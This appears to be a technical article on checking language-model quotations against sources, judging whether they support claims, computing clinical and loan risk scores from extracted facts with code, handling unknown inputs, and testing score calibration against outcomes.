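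A program can replace a near match with the passage it most resembles, rather than reject it. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this when checking citations in academic papers. A model returns up to ten sentences from the cited paper, and code matches each one to a real sentence. The code looks first for an identical sentence, then for one that contains the model's text or is contained in it, and finally for one with enough words in common. Fewer than 0.1% of the model's sentences failed all three searches.

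A common measure of shared words is Jaccard similarity. If *A* and *B* are the sets of different words in two passages, it is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose a letter says "stop apixaban 5 mg twice daily after discharge", and the model quotes it with "continue" in place of "stop". The two versions have seven of their nine distinct words in common, a similarity of 0.78. A program with a threshold of 0.7 would replace the misquotation with the real sentence, which would contradict the claim. The system therefore has to repair quotations before checking whether they support the claims.

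*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of repair, using a threshold of 0.7, with two other methods. One only prompts the model to quote verbatim. The other restricts decoding so that, within a quotation, the model can only choose tokens that continue a passage in the source.

Quotations were scored from 0 to 100 on how well they overlapped with the passages marked as the correct evidence. On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B scored 12.8 with the prompt alone, 55.1 with restricted decoding and 61.9 with repair. But on biomedical questions, Gemma 3 12B scored 28.8 with the prompt alone and about 21 with either of the other methods. Restricted decoding guarantees that the quoted words come from the source, but the model can still quote the wrong passage.

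Without such help, small models often misquote. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model extract facts from air accident reports. When the prompt contained four fixed examples, 54.0% of the model's quotations were verbatim. Choosing examples from similar accidents instead raised this to 59.5%, but the share of replies that met all the format requirements fell from 42.7% to 33.3%.

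The verbatim check takes little enough computing to run on millions of quotations. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) used a model to extract facts about tropical plants and animals from an encyclopedia. Code rejected about a million of the model's records, roughly 15% of the cases in which the model gave a value, because their quotations did not occur in the entry. Although only exact matches were supposed to pass, a later audit of 5.4 million saved quotations found only 90.1% of them in the source text, so the check is worth repeating on stored data.

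In Wang's project, an exact match also proves little about the facts, because another language model wrote the encyclopedia entries. If an entry wrongly says a plant is harmless to cats, a record can quote it exactly and still be wrong.

### Fourteen models on 222 clinical questions

Zhang and colleagues found that the largest loss for most models came after the verbatim check. For each claim with at least one verbatim quotation, a judge model decided whether the quotations supported it fully, partially or not at all, or contradicted it. All figures in the table are percentages of the model's claims:

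| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quotation | Fully supported | Fully supported after a further search | Fully supported with a revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 66.8 | 90.0 | 67.9 |
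| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 60.3 | 92.6 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 | 68.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 86.0 | 46.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 36.3 | 81.6 | 47.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 45.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 21.1 | 43.3 | 25.8 |
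| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 8.3 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 gave verbatim quotations for about the same share of their claims, 98.0% and 98.3%, but GPT-5.4 fully supported twice as large a share. A developer who ran only the verbatim check would miss this difference. Of Opus 5's 658 claims, 645 had a verbatim quotation. The judge rated 244 of those 645 claims fully supported, 399 partially supported and two unsupported.

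Of the 401 partially supported claims, 347 contained a detail that was missing from the quotation. In one answer, Opus 5 advised telling a patient about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation mentioned the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the twelfth week. In another 40 claims, Opus 5 made a stronger recommendation than the guideline did, for example by changing "may consider" to "should". In the rest, it extended a statement to more patients or presented an association as a cause.

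Opus 5 wrote more long claims than GPT-5.4, and long claims are harder to support, but this explains only a small part of the gap between them. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, 37.8% of Opus 5's were supported, compared with 76.9% of GPT-5.4's. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4, with its own rate of support at each length, its share would have risen to about 45%.

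Most of the missing evidence was available to the models. For claims that were only partially supported because of an added detail, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash search for better passages in the guideline sections the model had read. With those passages, Opus 5's share rose to 85.1%. This figure may be somewhat too high, because code checked that the new passages were verbatim but no separate judge checked that they supported the claims. Still, it suggests that Opus 5 mostly took its details from the guidelines and quoted too little of them.

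Part of the problem was the original prompt, which asked for a "SHORT" passage. When a revised prompt asked for a passage that supported every point in the claim, the quotations became about a quarter longer and the share of fully supported claims rose for 13 of the 14 models. Developers can make the same change with little effort, but nearly half of Opus 5's claims still lacked full support after it.

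These results come from favourable conditions, because a model wrote the questions from particular guideline sections and so the answers were known to be there. In practice, a system would also face questions that its documents don't answer. The figures also vary between runs. On two repeats with the original prompt, Opus 5 reached 43.4% and 43.2%, and GPT-5.4 reached 81.3% and 78.5%.

A claim is much easier to support with a quotation when it states a single fact. In an audit of 100 of Wang's records, which excluded sensitive topics such as toxicity, the quotation supported the recorded value every time. So one remedy is to split long explanations into short claims, each with its own quotation.

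### How far to trust the support judge

The support judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, received only the question, the claim and the quotations. It rated each claim three times, and the majority rating was final. To test the judge, two of the paper's authors independently labelled 70 cases without seeing its ratings. The judge had rated 30 of these as fully supported, 30 as partially supported and 10 as neither.

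They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The first annotator agreed with the judge in 64 of the 70 cases, or 91.4%. Chance alone would produce 39.6% agreement given how often each used each label, so κ is 0.858. The second annotator's κ with the judge was 0.810, and the two annotators' κ with each other was 0.853. The judge therefore agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other.

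When the annotators disagreed with the judge, they were mostly more lenient. Both accepted all 30 claims the judge rated fully supported. Of the 30 it rated partially supported, one annotator considered four fully supported and the other five. If the judge was equally strict with all of Opus 5's claims, the model's true share of fully supported claims would be about 45% to 47% instead of 37.1%. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but the adjustment would not close the gap with GPT-5.4, whose share would also rise.

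The percentages also depend on the judge. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, GPT-5 mini rated 38.9% of Opus 5's and 76.3% of GPT-5.4's as fully supported, close to the original results. Grok 4.3 rated fewer as fully supported, 29.6% and 64.1%. The difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 is therefore more reliable than either model's percentage. The original judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was also one of the 14 models tested, but the other judges' ratings showed no sign that it favoured its own answers.

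People don't always agree about support either. In a study by He and colleagues, three experts classified 1,444 citations from academic papers. A citation might be accurate or partially supported, or the cited paper might be unrelated, discuss the topic without making the claim, report different figures or contradict the claim. After several rounds of practice, the experts' agreement was 0.748, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters. In a well-known case of miscitation, later authors widely cited a 1980 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as evidence that opioids carried a low risk of addiction.

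He and colleagues also found that the form of a claim can mislead a judge. A sentence may combine several claims, or mix the source's findings with the writer's own conclusions. Their system first rewrites the sentence to keep only the part that the citation should support, and states each point explicitly. All 18 classifiers they tested improved with this step and a better search for evidence, mostly because of the better evidence.

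A judge that sees only the quotation can also miss its context, such as a heading "stopped on admission" above the drug in the pharmacist's letter. Giving the judge the surrounding passage would expose the mistake, but the judge may then accept a claim because of words that the reader can't see in the quotation. A system can test the claim twice, once with the quotation alone and once with its context.

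### Rules that no model can waive

A system can make its answer depend on these checks. In the fact-checking system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, models propose and judge the evidence, but code determines the verdict. They used 300 real claims that fact-checkers had investigated, each with a fixed packet of passages, usually eight. Some passages dealt with the claim, while others had been written for different claims. The system processes each claim in four steps:

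1. Two model roles propose findings. Each finding consists of quotations and a statement that they support or refute the claim.
2. Code deletes every quotation that does not occur in the passage it cites. If a finding has no valid quotations left, the code discards it.
3. A third role, the auditor, reads the remaining quotations in context without knowing which side they were meant to support. It decides whether they show that the claim is true, that it is false, or neither.
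4. Code accepts a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the original proposal and the finding passes several further rules. If all the accepted findings support the claim, the verdict is "supported". If all of them refute it, the verdict is "refuted". With findings on both sides the verdict is "conflicting", and with no findings the system abstains.

Another model role then writes the explanation. If that role reaches a different verdict, the one from the code stands.

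These rules made the system more cautious but not clearly more accurate. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in every role, the system reached a verdict on 166 of the 300 claims and was right about 78% of them. When asked directly for a verdict, the same model decided 203 claims and was right about 75% of them. With abstentions counted as "not enough information", the system was right on 164 of all 300 claims and the single model on 186.

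Using the system's verdict where it had one and the single model's elsewhere worked better, giving 195 correct answers. Asking the single model five times and taking the majority answer gave 196 at a similar cost. So the main benefit of the rules is the record of quotations behind each verdict, which a majority vote doesn't provide.

Fixed rules also block good evidence. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and three passages put the share at 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. In one version of the system, both proposing roles quoted these figures and the auditor agreed that they refuted the claim. But the system abstained because a rule required the claim to state the period of any numerical comparison, and this claim gave no dates.

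The rules also don't guarantee that the evidence is relevant. In one test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed all the passages that dealt with each claim, and the system still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The system judged it refuted based on a passage about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine, and the auditor had approved it. Some of the other passages may have been relevant by chance, since 28 of the 38 verdicts were correct.

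A similar rule can apply to scores. If the model can't supply a valid quotation for its answer about apixaban, the program can leave the score blank and pass the letter to the pharmacist. In a stricter design, code computes the score from the quoted facts.

### True quotations from only one side

Suppose a discharge letter lists "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" among the patient's medicines, with a note two pages later that the hospital stopped the drug because of bleeding. A model answers that the patient takes apixaban and quotes the list. The claim has a citation, the quotation is exact, and a judge that sees only the claim and the quotation will rate the claim fully supported. These checks would give the same results if the note were not in the letter, so they can't detect that the letter contradicts the answer.

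An explanation of a risk score can be one-sided in the same way. In Jang and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-120b gave two opposite explanations for the same intensive-care patient, and exact quotations from the record could have accompanied both.

Models may also miss contrary evidence because of where it appears. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that 81.8% of citations on the biomedical questions pointed to the first two documents, although each question came with five on average. A correction in the fourth document could therefore easily go unmentioned.

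Pavlíček and colleagues built two safeguards against one-sided evidence into their system. One of the proposing roles has to look for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. The auditor has to assess every passage, including unquoted ones, and note any exceptions. But an unquoted passage can't become a finding, so it doesn't count directly towards the verdict.

These safeguards did not make the system good at recognizing conflicting evidence. None of its six versions correctly judged any of the 45 claims for which fact-checkers had found conflicting evidence, and only two of their 958 verdicts were "conflicting". The single 9-billion-parameter model got seven of the 45 right. A system can also miss a conflict because the auditor rejects a properly quoted finding, so these results don't directly measure one-sided quoting. But they show that telling a model to look for the other side is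 not enough to ensure that the system recognizes conflicting evidence.

A developer could also adapt the search that Zhang and colleagues used to find missing support. A second model would receive the claim and the whole source, and look for passages that contradict or qualify the claim. Code could confirm that those passages exist, and the product could show them next to the supporting ones. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because no text search can confirm that a contrary passage doesn't exist. To estimate how often the search misses such passages, the developer can insert contrary sentences at different places in test documents and count how many the search finds.

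## Letting code compute the score from extracted facts

A system can also have the language model extract facts from the document, each with a quotation, and then use code to turn those facts into a score by a fixed rule. The explanation lists each fact and the points it contributed. It always matches the score, because the score is the sum of those points.

When a model supplies both the findings and the verdict, the two often disagree. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had ten models assess the risk of bias in clinical trials with a tool from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. The tool has 22 questions about how researchers ran a trial, and fixed rules that turn the answers into a level of risk in each of five areas. The models answered the questions and also judged the risk directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent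 model, but its direct judgments differed from the levels the rules gave for its answers in 12% of cases by one of the paper's counts and at least 29% by another.

Medicine has many fixed rules of this kind. Emergency doctors use the HEART score for patients with chest pain. It adds up points for five items, and a total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 6 moderate risk and 7 or more high risk. For an invented patient, the explanation could look like this:

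| Item | Words in the note | Points |
|---|---|---|
| History | "brief stabbing pain, worse on pressing" | 0 |
| Heart tracing (ECG) | "ECG normal" | 0 |
| Age | "58-year-old man" | 1 |
| Risk factors | "hypertension, no other cardiac risk factors" | 1 |
| Troponin, a blood marker of heart damage | none | 0 to 2 |
| Total | | 2 to 4 |

A fixed list also makes one-sided quoting harder, because the model has to report on every item, including those that lower the total. The total is a rating, and it can be read as a probability only after someone measures how often patients with each total come to harm.

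### Present, absent or unknown

The troponin row is difficult because a test result missing from the note wasn't necessarily normal. Yet MedCalc-Bench, the standard benchmark for medical calculations by language models, treats unmentioned findings as absent or normal. Under that convention, this patient would get 2 points and a low risk, even if a blood test would have shown severe heart damage.

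Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested a system that keeps the two apart. It covers HEART and five other calculators, for pneumonia, sepsis, blood clots in the lungs (two of them) and kidney function. It works in five steps:

1. For every input, the model records whether the note says it is present (with its value), says it is absent, or leaves it unknown. It adds the shortest exact quotation that supports the claim, and a confidence.
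2. Code changes any claim whose quotation does not occur in the note to unknown. It also converts units and rejects implausible values.
3. Code computes every total that is still possible, given the unknowns.
4. If all these totals fall in one risk category, code returns that category. If not, it asks the clinician about an unknown input that could change the category, then returns to step 3 with the answer.
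5. If no question can settle the category, the system abstains.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, give the condition for a decision with a single threshold θ. If the lowest and highest possible totals are $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, the available facts settle the decision when

$$S_{\min} \geq \theta \quad \text{or} \quad S_{\max} < \theta.$$

For the patient in the table, the possible totals range from 2 to 4 and the threshold for moderate risk is 4, so the code has to request the troponin result. If he were 40 and had no risk factors, the possible totals would range from 0 to 2. He would be at low risk whatever the result, so the code would not request it.

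The system requests unknown inputs one at a time because the value of one can determine whether another matters. Suppose a patient has 2 documented points and two unknown inputs worth up to 1 point each. The total can reach 4 only if both add a point, so the code requests one of them first. If that input adds no points, the total can't exceed 3 and the second input is no longer needed.

### Testing the range on generated cases

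If the computed range were too narrow, the system could settle on a category too early. Vera Zúñiga therefore checked the code with property-based tests. An ordinary software test runs one hand-picked case and compares the output with the expected result. In a property-based test, the developer states something that must hold for every case, and a program generates many cases in search of one that breaks it. The tests covered two properties:

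- Whatever values the unknown inputs turn out to have, the total lies within the computed range.
- An input that the code has labelled irrelevant never changes the category.

To test the first property, a program can generate a random patient, hide some of the inputs and compute the range. It then fills in the hidden inputs with random values and computes the ordinary total. If faulty code gave a range of 2 to 3 for the patient in the table, a generated troponin result worth 2 points would produce a total of 4 and expose the error.

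These tests can't show that the developer has implemented the right rule. If the code assigned 1 point instead of 2 to a very high troponin, the range and the total would both contain the mistake, and every test would pass. Finding such a mistake requires comparing the code's results with an outside source. On real case reports, the code reproduced all of MedCalc-Bench's answers for four calculators, but only 51% for the kidney formula, because the benchmark sometimes uses an ideal or adjusted body weight instead of the actual one. Developers have to make and document choices like this even when the formula is published.

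### Results on synthetic and real notes

The main experiment used 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, 200 for each calculator. Vera Zúñiga left out inputs at random and selected cases so that half the notes had too little information to determine the category. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, which included misleading details such as readings from an earlier visit. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the facts, and a program with access to the hidden values simulated the clinician. In a harder version, the simulated clinician could not answer 10% of the questions and answered 5% wrongly.

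The table compares the system with three alternatives. One asks about every missing input, and another treats missing inputs as normal. The third is an agent in which Claude Opus 5.5 reads the note, asks the clinician its own questions, can run the calculator, and decides when to answer.

| | Ask about everything missing | Agent | Ask only what matters | Treat missing as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
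| Correct category | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| Questions per case | 1.78 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Questions that could not change the category | 48.1% | 9.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Answered before the category was settled | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Patients placed too low | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Correct category, unreliable clinician | 87.0% | 83.5% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Answered too early, unreliable clinician | 0% | 2.7% | 0% | 38.7% |

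Treating missing findings as normal put about one patient in twelve in too low a risk category. The share depends on how much the notes leave out. In further tests with perfect extraction, this rule gave the right category in 96.4% of cases when a tenth of the inputs were missing, and in 82.4% when half were.

With the unreliable clinician, the same convention appears to be the most accurate because the measure counts an abstention as an error, and a system using this convention rarely asks questions, so it rarely has to abstain. When it answered, it was right 89% to 91% of the time, compared with about 97% for the system that asks only what matters.

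On a set of messier notes, full of abbreviations and typing errors, the agent was right in 99.8% of cases, against 98.6% for the code with Haiku's extractions. The argument for code is that it never answered too early or asked a pointless question, and that anyone can check its arithmetic, rather than that it is more accurate than a leading model.

The design also works with a weaker model. With Qwen3.5 9B running on a laptop, the category was right in 99.8% of cases. The model overlooked 17% of the findings documented as absent in the notes, but it recorded them as unknown, so these errors led to extra questions rather than wrong answers. Recording an unmentioned finding as absent is more dangerous. Haiku did this about once in 45 cases, which explains most of its few wrong categories. A verbatim check can't prevent this error if the quotation is genuine but concerns something else.

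As a safeguard, the system can ask the clinician to confirm any value that could change the category if the model's recalibrated confidence in it is low. With a cut-off of 0.9, the system caught nine of Haiku's errors and asked only 0.90 questions per case. With a cut-off of 0.99, it caught 19 errors but asked 1.71 questions per case.

Real documents often lacked the facts needed to determine a patient's risk category. Among 584 published case reports from MedCalc-Bench, only 52% contained enough information to do so. The share was 90% for PERC, a rule for excluding lung clots in which a single failed criterion decides the result, and 13% for HEART. Treating missing inputs as normal gave the right category in 69% of all the reports, but in only 22% of those for HEART. A hospital's own notes may be more or less complete than published case reports.

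The true result lay outside the computed range in 5% to 7% of the reports, depending on the extractor, mainly because the model had extracted HEART inputs incorrectly. The property-based tests check that the range is right for the facts the code receives, so they don't catch these extraction errors.

Accuracy near 99% is probably too optimistic for real use. The synthetic notes were cleaner than real ones, and the model that wrote them came from the same family as Haiku, which may have raised Haiku's accuracy by about three points. No real clinician answered questions, and the case reports could not test that step. Vera Zúñiga, the paper's only author, was also the only physician who reviewed the calculators and the assumed patient population. The evidence is stronger that treating missing findings as normal causes harm, because this follows from the arithmetic and the real reports support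 it.

### Whether models can do this without code

In *ClinDet-Bench*, Watanabe and colleagues asked eight models to decide directly whether a patient met a clinical threshold, with "unable to determine" as an option. With complete information, the models were nearly perfect. When missing facts left the decision open, GPT-5.2 recognized this in 11% of cases with a plain prompt and in 57% when told to reason step by step. Of the eight models' 125 errors while reasoning, 102 came from assuming plausible values for the missing facts. Urging caution made Llama 4 Maverick better at recognizing open cases, but lowered its accuracy from 81% to 62% on cases where the available facts were incomplete but still settled the decision.

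Newer models do better. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) presents models with two incomplete cases and asks which one the facts settle. GPT-5.5 chose wrongly in 34% of pairs without reasoning and in under 2% at its highest reasoning setting. But other models were still biased. Adding a relevant fact to the unsettled case, without settling it, raised the error rate of Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning from 12.5% to 23.3%. The model seems to have treated having more relevant information as a sign that it had enough to settle the case. Code that computes the range doesn't have this bias and takes almost no compute.

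### Deriving the rule from a model's judgments

Many decisions have no published scoring rule. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives one from a language model. For a decision such as whether to approve a loan, the model describes situations that would lead to each outcome and reduces them to a short list of yes-or-no factors, such as stable employment or a good credit history. It then rates up to 256 combinations of these factors, choosing one of seven phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely" for each.

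A small statistical model is then fitted to those judgments by an algorithm that alternates between two tasks: estimating what probability each phrase stands for, and estimating the weight of each factor. If $x_j$ is 1 when factor *j* is favourable and 0 when it is not, the probability of approval is

$$P = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = c + \sum_j w_j x_j + \sum_{j<k} v_{jk}\, x_j x_k.$$

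The weight $w_j$ applies to a single factor, and $v_{jk}$ is an extra weight for two factors that occur together. In the paper's loan example, stable employment has a weight of 1.82 and a good credit history has a weight of 1.43. With an assumed constant *c* of −2 and no other factors, an applicant with both would get a score of σ(1.25), or 0.78.

For a new applicant, the language model determines which factors the application settles. It fills in the rest 50 times with plausible values, and the score is the average of the 50 results. Here the method differs from Vera Zúñiga's. If an applicant would score 0.9 with sufficient collateral and 0.5 without it, and both seem equally plausible, IDEA returns 0.7. An applicant whose facts are all known and add up to 0.7 gets the same score. If IDEA returned the range 0.5 to 0.9 instead, the bank would know to ask about the collateral.

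People can edit the weights. If a bank isn't allowed to use credit history, it can set that factor's weight, and every extra weight involving it, to zero. In the example above, this lowers the score to σ(−0.18), or 0.46. When He, Jiang and colleagues instead told models in the prompt to ignore a factor, its influence fell by only 6% to 43%. Editing the weights removes all of the factor's influence within the formula, but credit history could still affect the score indirectly, because the language model reads about it when filling in missing factors. The edit also lowers the score of everyone with a good credit history, so the bank would have to recalibrate the scores.

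The paper calls IDEA's probabilities calibrated but doesn't test whether they match observed frequencies. It tests whether they lead to correct decisions and rank pairs of cases properly. The weights summarize a language model's judgments about loans, which may not match how borrowers behave.

### What a fixed list of factors misses

The main objection to all these designs is that a rule ignores whatever its authors left out. One loan applicant in the IDEA paper had been a bank customer for 15 years, but no factor covered this, and IDEA scored the loan at only 0.67, though the bank approved it. In another case, none of the factors covered warning signs in the options market, so IDEA gave a share price an 81% chance of rising, but the price fell. Someone reading the whole file might have noticed either fact.

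Research on image classifiers and similar systems supports the objection. According to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), models that must base their predictions on named concepts are often less accurate than unrestricted models. Some developers let other information bypass the concepts, but then the concepts no longer explain the whole prediction.

IDEA lost a moderate amount of accuracy when its list of factors was incomplete. Three credit analysts named nine factors for loan decisions and the language model named seven, six of which were also on the analysts' list. Adding the analysts' factors that the model had missed, such as the existing relationship with the bank, raised accuracy by 2.3 points. He, Jiang and colleagues also removed factors, starting with the most important to make the test harder. Accuracy on loans fell from 68.9% to 64.8% with 30% of the factors removed,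 and to 54.1% with half removed.

Using factors also did not make IDEA less accurate than having the same model state a probability directly. Across five sets of decisions, Qwen3 32B was right 78.6% of the time with IDEA and 73.2% without it. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the figures were 71.6% and 71.4%. IDEA needs about 56 requests to the model per case instead of one to three.

Experts could also use the factors to correct mistakes. On 100 cases that IDEA got wrong, their edits fixed 38, while the same advice given as instructions to a model that reasoned step by step fixed 12. The test included only IDEA's errors, so it can't show how many correct decisions the edits would have made wrong.

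The bias assessments are less conclusive. In one comparison by Huang and colleagues, applying Cochrane's rules to Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers matched expert labels 70.8% of the time, and the model's direct judgment matched them 67.9% of the time. For GPT 5.1, the two methods were about equal. But in another of their counts, Gemini's direct judgment was right and the rules were wrong in 635 of 2,769 cases, while the reverse was true in only 170. That would put direct judgment ahead by 17 points, and the paper does not reconcile the figures.

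A scorer trained on past outcomes can beat a language model's judgment where it was trained and lose elsewhere. Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, had a small Llama model extract facts about children with suspected appendicitis, and passed them to a classifier trained on one German hospital's records. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight here to the children with and without appendicitis:

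| | Classifier, own hospital | GPT-5.5, own hospital | Classifier, second hospital | GPT-5.5, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis cases missed | 2 of 86 | 17 of 86 | 15 of 230 | 78 of 230 |
| False alarms | 28 of 116 | 34 of 116 | 43 of 71 | 10 of 71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 86.8% | 75.5% | 66.5% | 76.0% |

At the second hospital, the classifier still missed far fewer cases, but it wrongly flagged most of the healthy children. The notes were synthetic, based on real records. The extracted facts included the length of the hospital stay, which a doctor doesn't know when making the diagnosis.

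Scoring rules can include items that require judgment. HEART includes how suspicious the patient's history sounds, and the Wells score for lung clots includes whether a clot is the most likely diagnosis. A model that fills in such an item must use its own judgment, but the rule limits how many points the item can add, and a reviewer can see how many it added.

Developers can also use a model to suggest more factors for the list without letting the model set the score. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), the model only proposes candidate rules, and the ones to keep are selected by statistical tests on patient data. The score will still omit any factor that the model never proposes or the hospital never recorded.

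## Testing scores against what turned out to be true

A HEART total always matches the points listed beside it, but only patients' outcomes can show how much danger a total of 4 indicates. The same goes for a confidence score or a trust rating. To test any of them, a developer needs cases with known answers and a procedure fixed in advance:

1. Define the event, and write a grading rule that says what counts as true, before anyone sees a score.
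2. Collect cases like those the system will meet in use, and label each one with what turned out to be true.
3. Set some of the cases aside. Use the others to choose the model, the prompt and the scale.
4. Run the system on the unseen cases with the exact prompt and model version that will go into use. Keep every raw reply, including refusals and replies without a valid score.
5. Plot the scores against the outcomes, compute the measures, and report each figure with its margin of error.

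### Grading rules and test cases

For the pharmacist's question about the blood thinner, the event might be that the patient is taking one on the day of discharge. The grading rule then has to cover cases such as a drug that starts the following week or a letter that contradicts itself. Graders should not see the scores, because a score of 98 can influence them when they are unsure.

Grading errors can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a model states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, but the grader rejects one in twenty of its correct answers. The model then appears to be right about 90% of the time, and so overconfident by about 5 points.

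Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found errors of this kind in an audit that gave AI agents from six companies 41 questions about a synthetic collection of financial documents. The grading program accepted an answer if it contained the expected text, a listed alternative or a number close enough to the right one. It rejected correct answers in forms that nobody had listed, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Accepting a few more equivalent forms changed 46 verdicts from wrong to right. Two questions contradicted their source documents. On a third, the program required a detail that the question hadn't asked for, and only the three agents that happened to mention it ever got credit. Running the same program again would have repeated all these mistakes, so a developer who grades by program should also read a sample of its verdicts.

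The choice of cases matters as much as the grading. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) advise testing a model on data that represent the population and setting where people will use it. UK Biobank, a large British research database, covers only people aged 40 to 69, so a test on it doesn't show how a model performs for anyone else. Every input must also be available when the model is used, so a model that surgeons consult before an operation can't rely on measurements taken during it. For a language model, the test set should contain long, badly scanned and irrelevant documents in the same proportions as users submit them.

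Testing on unseen cases reduces the effect of luck. If a developer tries ten prompts and reports the best one's result on the same cases used to choose it, that result is partly due to chance.

The test has to use the same prompt as the system in use, because Kim and Kang showed that the text before an answer can reverse which of two scoring methods does better. The test record should also include the model version and the date, because a provider's update can change both the answers and their calibration. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) limits its conclusions to the versions and dates tested for this reason.

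The developer also needs a rule for missing scores. On ConfidenceBench, the set of 200 unpublished questions described earlier, GPT-5 Nano gave no valid answer 18.7% of the time. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each such reply as a random guess with a confidence of 25, because leaving them out would favor models that refuse the hardest questions. This rule is fair for comparing models, but a developer whose product shows no score after a refusal should report the refusal rate separately and test calibration on the scores users see.

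### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows the score on the horizontal axis and the share of cases that turned out true on the vertical axis. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high, and points above it mean they are too low.

These are the points for the 87 open conjectures that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra tried to settle in the experiment by Khaitan and colleagues:

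| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

All five points lie far below the diagonal. The first four also rise from left to right, which reflects the ranking ability that the AUROC of 0.714 measured. The last point represents a single unsolved problem, so it gives almost no evidence about the true success rate. Even the fourth point, with three solutions in eight attempts, is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 14% to 69%. A diagram should therefore show the number of cases in each point.

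Riley and colleagues recommend fitting a smooth curve to the individual cases and showing a histogram of the scores underneath. Grouped points can hide errors, and a researcher can choose the number of groups that makes a model look best. In their example, a model estimated the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack for 38,642 patients. The number of deaths was 1.01 times the number predicted, and the curve stayed close to the diagonal up to a risk of 0.15. Above 0.2, where there were fewer patients, the estimates were too high, and grouped points alone would have hidden the size of the error. A smooth curve is less useful for stated scores that take only a handful of values, because each value can have its own point.

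### The calibration slope

The calibration slope reduces the diagram to a straight line. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A standard statistical program finds the values of *a* and *b* that best fit the outcomes:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{1-P(y=1)} = a + b\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

If *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1, the fitted line leaves the scores unchanged. A slope below 1 means the scores are overconfident, in the sense that they are too close to 0 or 1. For example, if *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.5, cases scored 0.95 come true about 81% of the time, and cases scored 0.05 about 19% of the time. A slope above 1 means the scores are too cautious.

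Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the developer has to move them slightly inwards first. Liu and colleagues found that the size of this adjustment had little effect in their test of decision models. Using 0.01 instead of 0.0001 changed no model's median slope by more than 0.09.

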